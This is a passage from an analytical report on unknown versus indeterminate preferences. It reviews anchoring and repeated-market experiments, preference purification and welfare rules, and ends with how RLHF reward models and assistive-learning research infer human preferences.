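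A fuller test could use two unfamiliar teas. The experimenter would use blind choice to convince half of the participants that they had picked the first tea and the other half that they had picked the second. Everyone would then drink both teas equally often for a month. Otherwise, a person who believed she liked the first tea might never drink the second, and her mistake could last indefinitely even though her taste was fixed. If the groups still differed after the month, a defender of the ignorance reading would have to say that a month of tasting had taught the participants very little.

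### Random numbers and orderly prices

An arbitrary number, like an imaginary choice, can influence how people value things. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would pay a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a real sale might follow. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

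Ariely and colleagues explain this combination with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the average bottle, she will treat that as a precedent and price the rare bottle higher. Her later prices will be orderly, but they will depend on an arbitrary first price. In this report's terms, she had an imprecision interval and settled on a point inside it.

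Students might have misjudged the products, so the researchers also used an unpleasant noise that people could hear in full before pricing it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Each person then priced noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds three times each, naming the smallest payment they would accept to listen. People whose first question mentioned 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those whose question mentioned 10 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

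The gap between the groups did not shrink significantly over the nine trials. Random pushes had nearly lost their effect on the Annas after ten signals, so the participants look more like Beas, although they did not receive nine new signals. They heard the noise only when they had named a low enough price, on average 2.8 times in the group that started high and 4.5 times in the group that started low. They had also heard the noise at the outset, and hearing it again may have taught them little about what it was worth to them.

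The gap could also persist just because people stay consistent with their earlier answers. In another experiment, 90 people priced noises ten times as long as the earlier ones, either from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest.

| Length of the noise | Price when lengths rose | Price when lengths fell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 (first) | $2.01 (last) |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
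| 600 seconds | $7.15 (last) | $5.16 (first) |

The order of the noises affected every price. Everyone seems to have started from a rough figure and adjusted it up or down, which they could do without a settled view of how bad the noise was.

If people treated the numbers as hints about a fixed price, the order of the hints shouldn't matter. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 44 people who priced three different noises after seeing 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started with 10 cents and had just seen 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started with 90 and had just seen 10 asked for 63. The first number still mattered more than the latest one. This is evidence against the idea that people learn by weighing all the numbers equally, and it is what we would expect if they settled on a price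 early. The results could still fit an unknown preference, because a person who named a high price for the first noise may have mistaken that answer for evidence of how much she dislikes noise.

The 90 people who priced the longer noises also ranked 300 seconds of noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. Their starting numbers changed their prices but not this ranking. They may have had a fixed dislike of the noise and not known how to express it in dollars. But a switching price is the rate at which a person trades noise for dollars, so if they had no such rate, their dislike left the price undetermined. First questions also affected choices that didn't involve money. When 59 people chose between enduring the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, they accepted an average of 162 seconds of noise after a first question that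 mentioned three minutes, compared with 82 seconds after a question that mentioned one minute.

A set of utility functions like *U* can represent this combination well. All the functions might rank a spoiled carton of milk as worse than the noise but assign the noise different values in cents. As with the mug, the price could then be either missing or unknown.

Later work casts doubt on how strongly arbitrary numbers affect prices. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that studies of how seeing a number affects people's valuations had given inconsistent results, unlike studies of how it affects their estimates of facts. A large meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, finds a large effect overall, even after correcting for publication bias, but the effect is smaller or absent when the number is random or people have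 incentives to answer carefully.

A fair test of randomized starting points needs both random numbers and careful answers, and the effect is least certain in experiments that have both. A weak effect makes fading harder to detect. If the number moves prices by only five cents at first, an experimenter would need a very large group to tell whether the difference has disappeared after nine trials. But a weak effect doesn't favor the ignorance reading, because a woman with no price for the mug can ignore a random number as easily as a woman who has one.

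## Convergence under repetition and reflection

The economist Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people discover their own attitudes, including their attitude to risk, much as they discover other features of their surroundings. His discovered preference hypothesis predicts that people's choices will come closer to their underlying preferences as they gain practice, if they have a reason to choose well. If the hypothesis is right, the woman with the mug should name about $6.20 after enough rounds of trading, whether she started at $4 or $8.

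The main evidence for it came from a well-known anomaly. People usually ask much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, although standard theory predicts nearly equal amounts. Isoni (2011), in *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets*, describes many experiments in which this gap shrank when people took part in the same auction repeatedly.

Some of that improvement may be unrelated to tastes. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, separate learning how a task works from learning one's own values. A seller who has always known that the lowest price she would accept is $6.20 might ask for $9 in her first auction because she is used to haggling, and stop once she sees that asking for more doesn't earn her more.

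### Following the price

According to the shaping hypothesis, the gap can also shrink because people move their valuations toward the market prices they have observed, even when those prices carry no information about what the object is worth to them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden contrast this hypothesis with Plott's in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003).

Suppose five people would sell a mug for $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8, and five others would buy one for $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6. In a second-price auction, the second-lowest asking price sets the price for sellers and the second-highest bid sets it for buyers, so both prices are $5. In a fourth-price auction, the fourth-lowest asking price is $7 and the fourth-highest bid is $3. If everyone then moves halfway toward the price they saw, the second-price auction lowers the average asking price from $6 to $5.50 and raises the average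 bid from $4 to $4.50. The fourth-price auction raises the average asking price to $6.50 and lowers the average bid to $3.50.

| | Average asking price | Average bid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the auction | $6.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| After a second-price auction | $5.50 | $4.50 | $1.00 |
| After a fourth-price auction | $6.50 | $3.50 | $3.00 |

Most of the early experiments used second-price auctions, so the gap between asking prices and bids could have shrunk because of the auction rule rather than because people discovered their preferences. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler compared two auction rules in groups of ten people trading coffee mugs. Over the rounds, asking prices fell and bids rose in second-price auctions, but the reverse happened in ninth-price auctions. How much a person likes a mug shouldn't depend on the auction rule, so it is hard to explain these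 results as people discovering a fixed value.

But prices from earlier rounds weren't the only influence. Isoni points out that people asked for more and bid less under the ninth-price rule even in the first round, as if they anticipated the prices it would produce.

### Where the two hypotheses disagree

Someone who is discovering her value and someone who is copying the market will often change their prices in the same direction. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, suggest that markets most credibly reveal preferences by punishing errors, which they call market discipline. Suppose a seller's true value for a mug is $5, but she asks for $7 and the price turns out to be $6. She has missed a profit of $1, so she lowers her asking price next time. This moves her closer to both her true value and the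 market price, so a seller who was only copying the price would do the same.

The hypotheses make different predictions when a person's mistake costs her nothing. If the same seller asks for $7 and the price is $9, she sells and is glad she did. Under the market discipline hypothesis, she has no reason to change her asking price, but the shaping hypothesis predicts that she will ask for more next time.

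A 2003 experiment by Loomes and colleagues supported both ideas. They used auctions in which the median valuation set the price. After six rounds, the gap between buyers and sellers had disappeared from market prices, as market discipline predicts, but a smaller gap remained in individual valuations. In other auctions, some people traded a low-value lottery and others a high-value one, so the price depended on which lottery most of the group owned. People's valuations moved toward the price they saw.

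In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) then set up a market in which most people's mistakes had no consequences for them. Each of the 204 students owned a lottery and, in each of eight rounds, said which sums they would accept for it. The highest sum a student refused counted as her asking price. The median asking price in the group became the market price, and everyone who had asked for less sold at that price. Nobody saw a lottery's outcome until the session ended.

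Some students owned a poor lottery, which paid £9 with a 20 percent chance and £2 otherwise, and others owned a good one, which paid £14 with an 80 percent chance and £7 otherwise. Each group had equal numbers of poor-lottery and good-lottery owners, plus one student whose lottery paid either £7 or £9. Students could not ask for more than their lottery's best prize or less than its worst, so the price always fell between £7 and £9.

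Owners of the poor lottery asked for £4.64 on average in the first round and saw an average price of £7.93. Most of them sold in every round, so they had no costly mistakes to correct. Yet by the eighth round their average asking price had risen to £5.67. In control groups where everyone owned the poor lottery, the average asking price fell from £4.25 to £3.83. Owners of the good lottery, who kept seeing low prices, lowered their average asking price from £10.91 to £10.09, while the average in their control groups hardly changed.

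The experimenters then grouped owners of the same lottery for eight more rounds, so that some of them would now lose money by asking for too much or too little.

| Groups | Average price in the first round | Average price in the eighth round |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lottery, after seeing high prices | £5.53 | £4.42 |
| Poor lottery, control | £4.15 | £3.68 |
| Good lottery, after seeing low prices | £10.55 | £10.33 |
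| Good lottery, control | £11.46 | £10.93 |

The difference from the control groups fell from £1.38 to £0.74 for the poor lottery and from £0.91 to £0.60 for the good lottery. Owners of the poor lottery had also lowered their asking prices as soon as they joined a new group, before they saw any new price. Isoni and colleagues take this as a hint that people have some kind of underlying values, though not precise ones.

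A second experiment used expectations instead of past prices. All the students owned a lottery that paid £50 with a 5 percent chance and £1 otherwise. They first predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. Some saw a list that drew attention to high prices, and others saw one that drew attention to low prices. In the first round, market prices averaged £10.19 among students who had seen the high list and £6.90 among those who had seen the low one. By the eighth round, they averaged £6.33 and £4.38. The students had repeated the prediction question just before the eighth round, which may have widened the difference, but prices had also differed in the seventh round, at £6.06 and £4.61.

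Over the rounds, asking prices within a group tended to become more alike, while differences between groups grew. Comparing the groups shows that the members of any one group could have converged on a different price. An observer who followed only that group might conclude instead that its members were discovering what the lottery was worth to them.

### Why a price can stick

Isoni and colleagues explain the lasting differences with imprecision intervals. Suppose the woman with the mug is sure she would rather have $9 than the mug, but is unsure about amounts from $4 to $8. If she asks for $10 and the price is $9, she knows she has missed a good deal and will ask for less. If she asks for $8 and the price is $7, she can't tell whether she has missed one, so she has no clear mistake to correct. Market discipline therefore pulls prices toward the range where she is unsure, but has no effect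 within it. Two groups of similar women could keep trading indefinitely, one at $5 and the other at $7.

Isoni and colleagues describe such a trader as knowing that her value lies in the interval, but not exactly where. Their wording fits the ignorance reading, but the explanation works equally well if she has no value inside the interval, because it requires only that she can recognize a bad deal outside it.

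Price effects can occur even if a person has an exact value and knows it. In Isoni's own model, people like a good deal and dislike a bad one, compared with the price they expected. Suppose a seller values a mug at $5 and expects it to sell for $8. If every dollar below the expected price feels like an extra loss of 50 cents, the lowest price *p* she will accept satisfies:

*p* − 5 = 0.5 × (8 − *p*).

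The lowest price she would accept for the mug is then $6. If she instead expected a price of $2, and each dollar above it felt like an extra gain of 20 cents, she would accept $4.50. She likes the mug equally in both cases. In the model, bad deals matter more than good ones, which fits the stronger effect of high prices in Isoni and colleagues' experiment.

Other evidence on shaping is mixed. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies* (2009) reports little evidence that people adjust their bids toward past prices, but strong evidence that they bid less after a bad outcome. Isoni reads the same results as showing some movement toward past prices.

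That work also bears on Plott's hypothesis through another anomaly, preference reversal, in which people choose a fairly safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. The usual pattern disappeared with some market experience, but with more experience people began to make the opposite error. Loomes and colleagues found in 2007 that repeated markets reduced the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices but did not reduce preference reversal. If trading generally led people to consistent underlying preferences, both anomalies should have faded.

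The auction results are good evidence that a few rounds of trading don't uncover a precise value, but weaker evidence that no such value exists. Unlike the Annas, the students saw only prices and received no new signals about their tastes, so a student who didn't know her attitude to risk had little chance to learn it.

### Growing consistency without prices or results

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) studied how people choose with practice when they have no prices to copy. They gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, and showed each menu five times. Participants saw no results during the experiment. They could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which meant choosing later, for a fee of 50 pence or cents, if that menu counted for payment.

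| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| All choices fit one strict ranking of the lotteries | 34% | 57.5% |
| All choices also fit expected utility theory | 24% | 40% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Put off at least one choice | 16% | 15% |

Dohmen and Gerasimou write that people may have been "discovering or constructing" their preferences. Greater consistency alone can't show which they were doing, since Anna and Bea would both become more consistent.

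Some of the improvement came from people getting better at the task. The share who chose a lottery that was plainly worse than another on the menu fell from 7 percent in the first round to 3 percent in the last. People who became consistent during the session also scored higher on a test of reasoning than people who never became consistent. Someone who already knew her preference could improve in the same way as she got used to the display.

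A person can be consistent within each of two rounds but rank the lotteries differently in each. Of the 81 people whose choices fit a strict ranking in both of the first two rounds, 42 kept the same ranking. Of the 141 whose choices did so in both of the last two rounds, 99 kept the same ranking. The rankings thus became steadier as well as more coherent, but this too could be because people learned what they already preferred or because they settled on a preference they didn't have before.

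A rule of thumb could also make choices faster and more consistent. Suppose someone always chooses the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing. In this experiment, that rule ranks the lottery with a 10 percent chance of paying nothing first, followed by those with 15 and 20 percent, then two with 25 percent and two with 62.5 percent. This order matches one of the three most common final rankings among people who fit expected utility theory. People with this ranking may have long disliked winning nothing, or they may have adopted the rule to make 75 difficult choices easier.

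At the end of the session, people whose choice from a pair of lotteries had changed between the first and fifth rounds saw the pair again and said which lottery they now preferred. The experimenters didn't remind them which choice had come first. About 71 percent named their later choice, 26 percent named their earlier one, and the rest didn't know. People might answer this way whether they had discovered a preference they already had or settled on one they had lacked.

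The choices people put off are a better sign that doubt persisted. In each round, the participants together put off between 95 and 100 of their 4,620 choices, with no downward trend. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that this may be what Sen called assertive incompleteness, which more thought or information wouldn't remove. But nobody received new information, so someone who didn't know their own attitude to risk might have stayed just as unsure, like the people in Nottingham whose imprecision intervals didn't shrink. About 40 percent of the postponements involved a single pair of lotteries with awkward probabilities and low expected winnings, and some people may have put off that choice to avoid the arithmetic.

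Randomizing the order of the menus would be more informative. In the first round, everyone saw the 15 menus in the same order. An experimenter could instead start a random half of the people with menus that make caution attractive and the other half with menus that make risk attractive, then compare the two groups' rankings in the fifth round. As with the random pushes for Anna and Bea, a lasting difference between the groups would be evidence of settling, but not proof.

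### Reconsidering on purpose

Practice may not lead people to reconsider a choice, so some experimenters ask them directly to do so. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, notes that Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in their paper on prospect theory that people would normally correct their departures from expected utility theory if they could. Kahneman later rejected a similar argument from Plott.

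In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether people want to make such corrections. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them revise. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar method with students' hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and found that reconsidered choices were on average more consistent with most of the rules of expected utility theory.

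These results suggest that people regard some of their inconsistent choices as mistakes. But a person can make such a mistake without having had a complete set of preferences beforehand. Suppose the woman chooses a mug over a pen, the pen over $6, and $6 over the mug. She accepts that her choices shouldn't go in a circle, so she agrees to reverse one of them.

| Choice she reverses | Her new ranking |
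|---|---|
| Mug over pen | Pen, $6, mug |
| Pen over $6 | $6, mug, pen |
| $6 over mug | Mug, pen, $6 |

Each reversal removes the circle and puts a different item first. The rule requires a change but doesn't specify which one. If one of the resulting rankings was hers all along, reflection may help her find it. Otherwise, she can satisfy the rule only by settling on one.

Whether different starting points lead to the same revision is therefore more informative than how many people revise. An experimenter could randomize which of the three choices to ask about first. If the woman would reverse the same choice whatever the order, her earlier attitudes probably favor one ranking. If people tend to reverse whichever choice comes up first, the order helped determine their final ranking. But a person with an unknown preference might also make the first repair they think of, so the experimenter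 should show people all three possible rankings before they decide.

Group discussion raises the same problem as the auctions. Suppose a health service asks people how many years of healthy life they would give up to avoid living with chronic pain, then lets them discuss the question in groups and asks again. If answers within each group become more alike, members may have helped one another notice what they already cared about, or they may have moved toward the first figure mentioned. To help tell these apart, the service could randomly assign each group an opening speaker who argues for a high or a low figure. If groups with different opening speakers still disagreed after a long discussion, agreement within a group would be poor evidence that its members had found their own values.

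### Tastes that the experimenter assigned

Even when a true preference exists, people may fail to find it. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) showed this by assigning tastes to 646 people in an online game. Players spent a budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. A unit of bread was always worth 65 points, which the experimenters converted into money. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but players began with only a rough guess that included a random error added by the experimenters. Players learned a fruit's exact value as soon as they bought one unit of it.

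Learning could hardly be easier, but trying a fruit meant buying less of something else. Suppose a player can buy one item in each round and thinks an untried fruit is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70. Trying it costs her 5 points on average, because she expects 60 points instead of the 65 she would get from bread. If the fruit turns out to be worth 70, she gains 5 points every time she can buy it again. With *n* later chances to buy it, trying the fruit is worthwhile on average only if:

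0.5 × 5 × *n* > 5.

She needs more than two later chances. If the fruit is rare or the game is nearly over, she should stay with bread, although there is an even chance that she would prefer the fruit.

| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every fruit | 16% | 50% |
| Tried every fruit that was really better than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Earnings in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 91% | 95% |

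Choices became steady before learning was complete. In the last of 20 rounds, 97 percent of players tried nothing new, although 42 percent still hadn't tried every fruit that was better than bread. About a third of players had tried every fruit that their guesses ranked above bread but had missed at least one that was really better. They had no obvious reason to look further. (Not every poor choice came from ignorance. In 21 percent of their choices, players bought a fruit they had already tried when a better one that they had also tried was available.)

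The starting guesses also had a lasting effect. Players who overestimated a fruit usually tried it and learned its true value, while those who underestimated it often left it alone. By the end, players' beliefs were too pessimistic on average. Where the random errors were smaller, raising the guess by 10 points made a player about 7 percentage points more likely to have tried the fruit by any given round, even though the guess had no effect on its value.

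Two people with exactly the same taste could therefore end up with different, stable choices because one started with a lower guess. Both would have an unknown preference, and both would look as settled as a Bea. So a failure to converge doesn't prove that people had no preference to find, any more than growing agreement within an auction group proves that its members found one.

Delaney and colleagues assigned every player's tastes, so their game can't show how people behave when they have no taste yet. But it could serve as a benchmark for the test with two unfamiliar teas if every player had to try every fruit. Because the tastes are assigned, players' starting guesses should then lose nearly all their influence, although a player learns much more from one purchase in the game than a person would from one cup of tea.

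## Consequences for inferring values from behavior

People who have to choose for someone else can rarely run experiments like these first. Suppose a helper must pick A or B for a woman who leans 60 to 40 toward A. The option she prefers is worth 10 to her, and the other is worth 0. The helper can pick now or first find out what she prefers, which subtracts 1 from that value.

If she has a preference she doesn't know, and there is a 60 percent chance that it is for A, picking A now is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Finding out first guarantees a match and is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the helper should find out.

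If she has no preference, there is nothing to find out. The cost buys at most an occasion for her to settle, and the value of that depends on what would happen without it. She might come to prefer whatever the helper gives her, in which case picking A at once is worth the full 10. Or she might later settle on A or B with chances of 60 and 40, whichever one she has, in which case the figures are 6 and 9 again. If *q* is the chance that she adapts to what she gets, picking A now is worth:

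10*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 + 4*q*.

Letting her settle first is worth 9, so the helper should pay for it only if *q* is below 3/4. (This counts a preference that the helper brought about as equal to one she formed by herself, which she might not accept.)

The helper usually won't know which reading is true. Suppose he thinks she has an unknown preference with probability *h*. Finding out gains 3 if she has one and loses 1 if she doesn't, so it is worthwhile whenever *h* is above 1/4. If the loss were 3 instead, the gain would fall to 1, and *h* would have to be above 3/4. When he has little to lose by asking, he should ask even if he thinks she probably has no preference. The choice between the readings matters more when he has more to lose.

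### Questions, defaults and influence

The two readings also call for different questions. If the woman has an unknown preference, the helper should ask questions whose answers depend on that preference and as little as possible on the wording. Asking repeatedly can also help. If each of 25 independent answers has a 60 percent chance of matching her preference, the majority will match it about 85 percent of the time. If she has no preference, the same 25 answers only measure how often she would give each answer, and the helper should instead ask what matters to her and let her decide.

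If he has to set a default, A is the better choice on the ignorance reading because it is more likely to be right. On the indeterminacy reading, neither A nor B would be a mistake, so he can choose for other reasons, such as which is easier to undo.

An existing preference provides a standard for judging a helper's influence. If a person already prefers A, a helper who praises B makes her more likely to choose wrongly. If she has no preference, his praise may lead her to form one, and she may be happy with B afterward. Her happiness wouldn't justify the steering, since she might have been just as happy if he had steered her to A. Any limit on his influence would have to rest on something other than a preference between A and B, such as her wish to decide for herself or her objection to his methods.

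Some policies work acceptably on both readings. The helper could ask neutrally, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and give her A on trial. Suppose she learns from the trial which option she prefers, and exchanging A for B lowers the value of the outcome by 2. If she has an unknown preference, the trial is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than finding out first. If she has none, she can settle during the trial. But people may grow fond of what they have, so a helper who profits from A shouldn't decide which option she tries first.

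### Purified preferences

Welfare economists face the helper's problem for whole populations. They traditionally judge policies by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and they infer those preferences from choices. When choices are inconsistent, many use preference purification, which attributes stable, consistent preferences to each person and treats choices that depart from them as mistakes. An economist using this method might conclude that the woman prefers A and errs 40 percent of the time.

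Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*) object that preference purification assumes each person has an inner rational agent and an outer psychological shell that prevents this agent from getting what she wants. Hausman (2016, *On the Econ within*) questions their main criticisms, including that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that little evidence supports claims about these preferences.

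Thoma argues that purification fails even without an inner agent. Someone choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near open country might pick the first on one day and the second on the next, and each day be willing to pay an extra euro to get her choice. A purifier must say she made a mistake on at least one of the days. But she may have no exact rate at which she trades space against commuting time.

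The economist Maurice Allais devised a harder case. A person chooses between lotteries 1 and 2, then between lotteries 3 and 4. In each lottery, a ticket drawn from 100 determines the prize.

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €250 million | €1.25 billion | nothing |
| Lottery 2 | €250 million | €250 million | €250 million |
| Lottery 3 | nothing | €1.25 billion | nothing |
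| Lottery 4 | nothing | €250 million | €250 million |

Many people choose 2 and then 3. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option is chosen, so they make no difference under expected utility theory. The other 11 tickets offer the same choice in both pairs, so anyone who follows the theory and prefers 2 to 1 must also prefer 4 to 3. A person who chose 2 and 3 can become consistent by switching from 2 to 1, which is riskier, or from 3 to 4, which is safer. Thoma grants that rationality requires this person to make one of these changes, but thinks that often nothing in the person's psychology determines which.

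Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for inferring that, because a person ought to have precise preferences, her welfare can be measured precisely. She may be required to settle on precise preferences without being required to settle on any particular ones. Until she does, what is good for her by her own standards may be indeterminate.

The argument rules out one way of inferring that a person has an unknown preference, but it doesn't show that any particular person lacks a preference. Thoma notes that precise measurement would be appropriate if people did have consistent inner preferences. An economist with independent evidence of such preferences would therefore not commit the fallacy. The evidence so far is of limited help. Practice makes people more consistent, but this doesn't show that they had a fixed preference all along.

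Thoma describes two practical dangers. One is overcorrection, as when a policymaker pays to stop someone from moving between two flats even though moving costs her nothing and neither flat is a mistake. The other is that analysts bring in their own values. Advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods of correcting for bias treat people as if they really wanted to be neutral toward risk.

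The purifier's best reply starts from what Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, calls structural rationality. A purified preference can be part of a coherent set of preferences that a person ought to have, and need not be hidden inside anyone. According to Thoma, when several coherent sets are possible, Beck appeals to further reasons for choosing among them. A government that must set a pension default needs such reasons, and a default that fits one of the sets doesn't contradict what anyone wants. Thoma accepts that the reasons may be good, but says that an economist who relies on them is no longer measuring only what people want, and should admit it.

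In the 60 to 40 case, this reply justifies making A the default, but not spending 1 to change a choice of B to A, which would be justified only if B were an error.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

Thoma sees two ways to avoid the fallacy, and regards the choice between them as partly moral and political. Economists can openly adopt an idea of welfare that doesn't rest only on what people want, or they can use a method that leaves some options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer such a method in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They describe each choice by its menu and by circumstances that a policymaker would consider irrelevant, such as the order of the options or a number the person has just seen. If her choice between x and y changes with these circumstances, x and y stay unranked.

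Suppose one woman, like the two groups who priced the unpleasant noise, would want 60 cents to listen after seeing a high number but only 40 cents after a low one. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then ranks listening for 70 cents above not listening, and not listening above listening for 30 cents, but it doesn't rank listening for 50 cents against not listening. They prove that when each circumstance activates its own utility function and can occur with any menu, the rule ranks x above y exactly when all of these functions do. Their rule then has the same form as the rule for the set *U*, with circumstances in place of the woman's possible prices.

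The rule can also handle choices that go in a circle. Suppose the woman who chose a mug over a pen, the pen over $6, and $6 over the mug takes the mug when all three are available. She never takes the pen when she could have the mug, and never takes $6 when she could have the pen, so the rule ranks the mug above the pen and the pen above $6. She takes $6 over the mug when those are the only two options, but takes the mug when the pen is also available, so the rule leaves the mug and $6 unranked. The analyst doesn't have to decide which of her choices was the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking never contains a circle if the analyst knows what she would choose from every finite menu.

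Bernheim and Rangel take guidance from the choices themselves, so their rule can be used whether or not a preference lies behind them. But the rule gives no ranking of A and B for a woman who picks A 99 times out of 100, unless the analyst has a reason to discard the exception. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard some choices, such as those a person made while confused, and ask them to justify each exclusion. An analyst who discarded every choice of B would be back to purifying preferences.

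The rule doesn't allow the helper to favor A on the grounds that A is more probable. But it can rank his policies as well as the options. If the woman would always rather answer a question than have him pick for her, asking ranks above picking, even though A and B remain unranked.

Economists can be similarly cautious when inferring the preferences of groups. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) assume that people who prefer one option choose it, but make no assumption about how people who have no preference choose. If 60 percent of people choose A, the share who prefer it could be anything from zero to 60 percent.

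Variation in an irrelevant factor, such as ballot order, narrows the range of preferences that could explain the votes. Suppose the order is unrelated to voters' preferences, and A gets 60 percent of the votes when listed first and 50 percent when listed second. At most 50 percent can prefer A and at most 40 percent can prefer B, so at least 10 percent have no preference between them. Beresteanu and Rigotti apply their method to two judicial elections in an Ohio county, where the order of candidates differed between precincts and had a small effect. More than 20 percent of the people who voted that day skipped these races.

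This method can detect incomplete preferences from choices alone, but only if people act on the preferences they have. If they don't, a voter with an unknown preference for B might also pick whoever comes first. In the model, nothing determines how undecided people choose, whether their preferences are unknown or missing. A's share could therefore fall after a campaign that makes A more attractive, so the fall wouldn't prove that the campaign had made people like A less.

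### One number for each option

Developers of language models meet the same 60 to 40 split when they train on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses, a reward model learns to give each response a number that predicts their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. The standard formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is:

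P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))).

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the rewards for A and B. A 60 to 40 split makes the difference between them ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split makes it zero, which is a tie. Any other difference ranks one response above the other. None of these values can mean that the two responses are unranked, so the model cannot represent a missing preference. A system that only maximizes reward will give the woman A every time.

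A third option makes the difference visible. Suppose people choose A over B 60 percent of the time, and a slightly improved A over the original 99 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply, so the odds that they choose the improved A over B should be 1.5 × 99 = 148.5 to 1, or more than 99 percent. But if A and B were unranked, the improvement might raise A's share against B only from 60 to 62 percent, much as Chang's better cup of tea was still no better than the coffee. Such a result would count against the model, but it wouldn't prove that a preference was missing, because someone who compares two versions of A more accurately than she compares A with B could produce it too.

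*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) criticizes the same formula for failing to account for evaluators' ignorance. Evaluators have limited time and attention, so a comparison may be hard because something important is hidden from them. The standard model treats every hard comparison, including this kind, as a small difference in reward.

### What the earlier results established

Researchers had already found that a machine can't learn what people want from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's reward function *R*, which records how much she values each action in each situation, from her planner *p*, which turns her values into behavior. An observer who knows her behavior *π* perfectly still has to solve:

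*p*(*R*) = *π*.

For any *R*, some planner produces the observed behavior. Suppose the woman chooses the mug over $5 but chooses $7 over the mug. She may have these preferences and choose well, have the opposite preferences and choose as badly as possible every time, or value everything equally and choose this way for no reason. All three explanations predict the same choices in every situation.

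Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer inferring values from behavior can't rely on the normal scientific practice of ruling out strange explanations because they are complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that contains the woman's behavior needs only a few more instructions to add a planner whose choices don't depend on her values. A realistic account of her values and biases needs more, and reversing both the values and the planner in that account barely lengthens it. The observer therefore has to assume something about when people choose well, and can't derive that assumption from the behavior.

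Even the strangest of these explanations assigns every option a number for how much the person values it. If a person values everything equally, every option gets the same number, and no preference is missing. Allowing for missing preferences would therefore add explanations to a list that behavior already can't narrow down.

Later work made the specific assumption that people are still learning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown to her. A robot sees which option she asks for and can carry out a different one. She then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees.

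Suppose option A always gives a person a reward of 5, while option B averages 8 but gave her only 2 the first time. If she always asks for whatever has been best so far, she will never ask for B again. A robot that assumes people mostly ask for what they like will conclude that she prefers A and keep giving it to her. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that follows her most frequent request can get stuck on the worse option like this. The robots they trained to help a learner first tried options on her behalf, then watched what she asked for, and then provided what seemed best.

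They also found that the best learners aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose each option either succeeds or fails, and a person repeats her request after a success and switches after a failure. She will do poorly alone, because she abandons good options after a single failure. But each request shows the robot whether the last option succeeded, so she and the robot together can do as well as the best possible learner.

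This is a pure case of the ignorance reading, because the rewards are fixed before the person tries anything. A robot that gave B to a woman with no preference would follow the same steps, but it might be creating a taste for B rather than helping her discover one.

### Letting people report doubt

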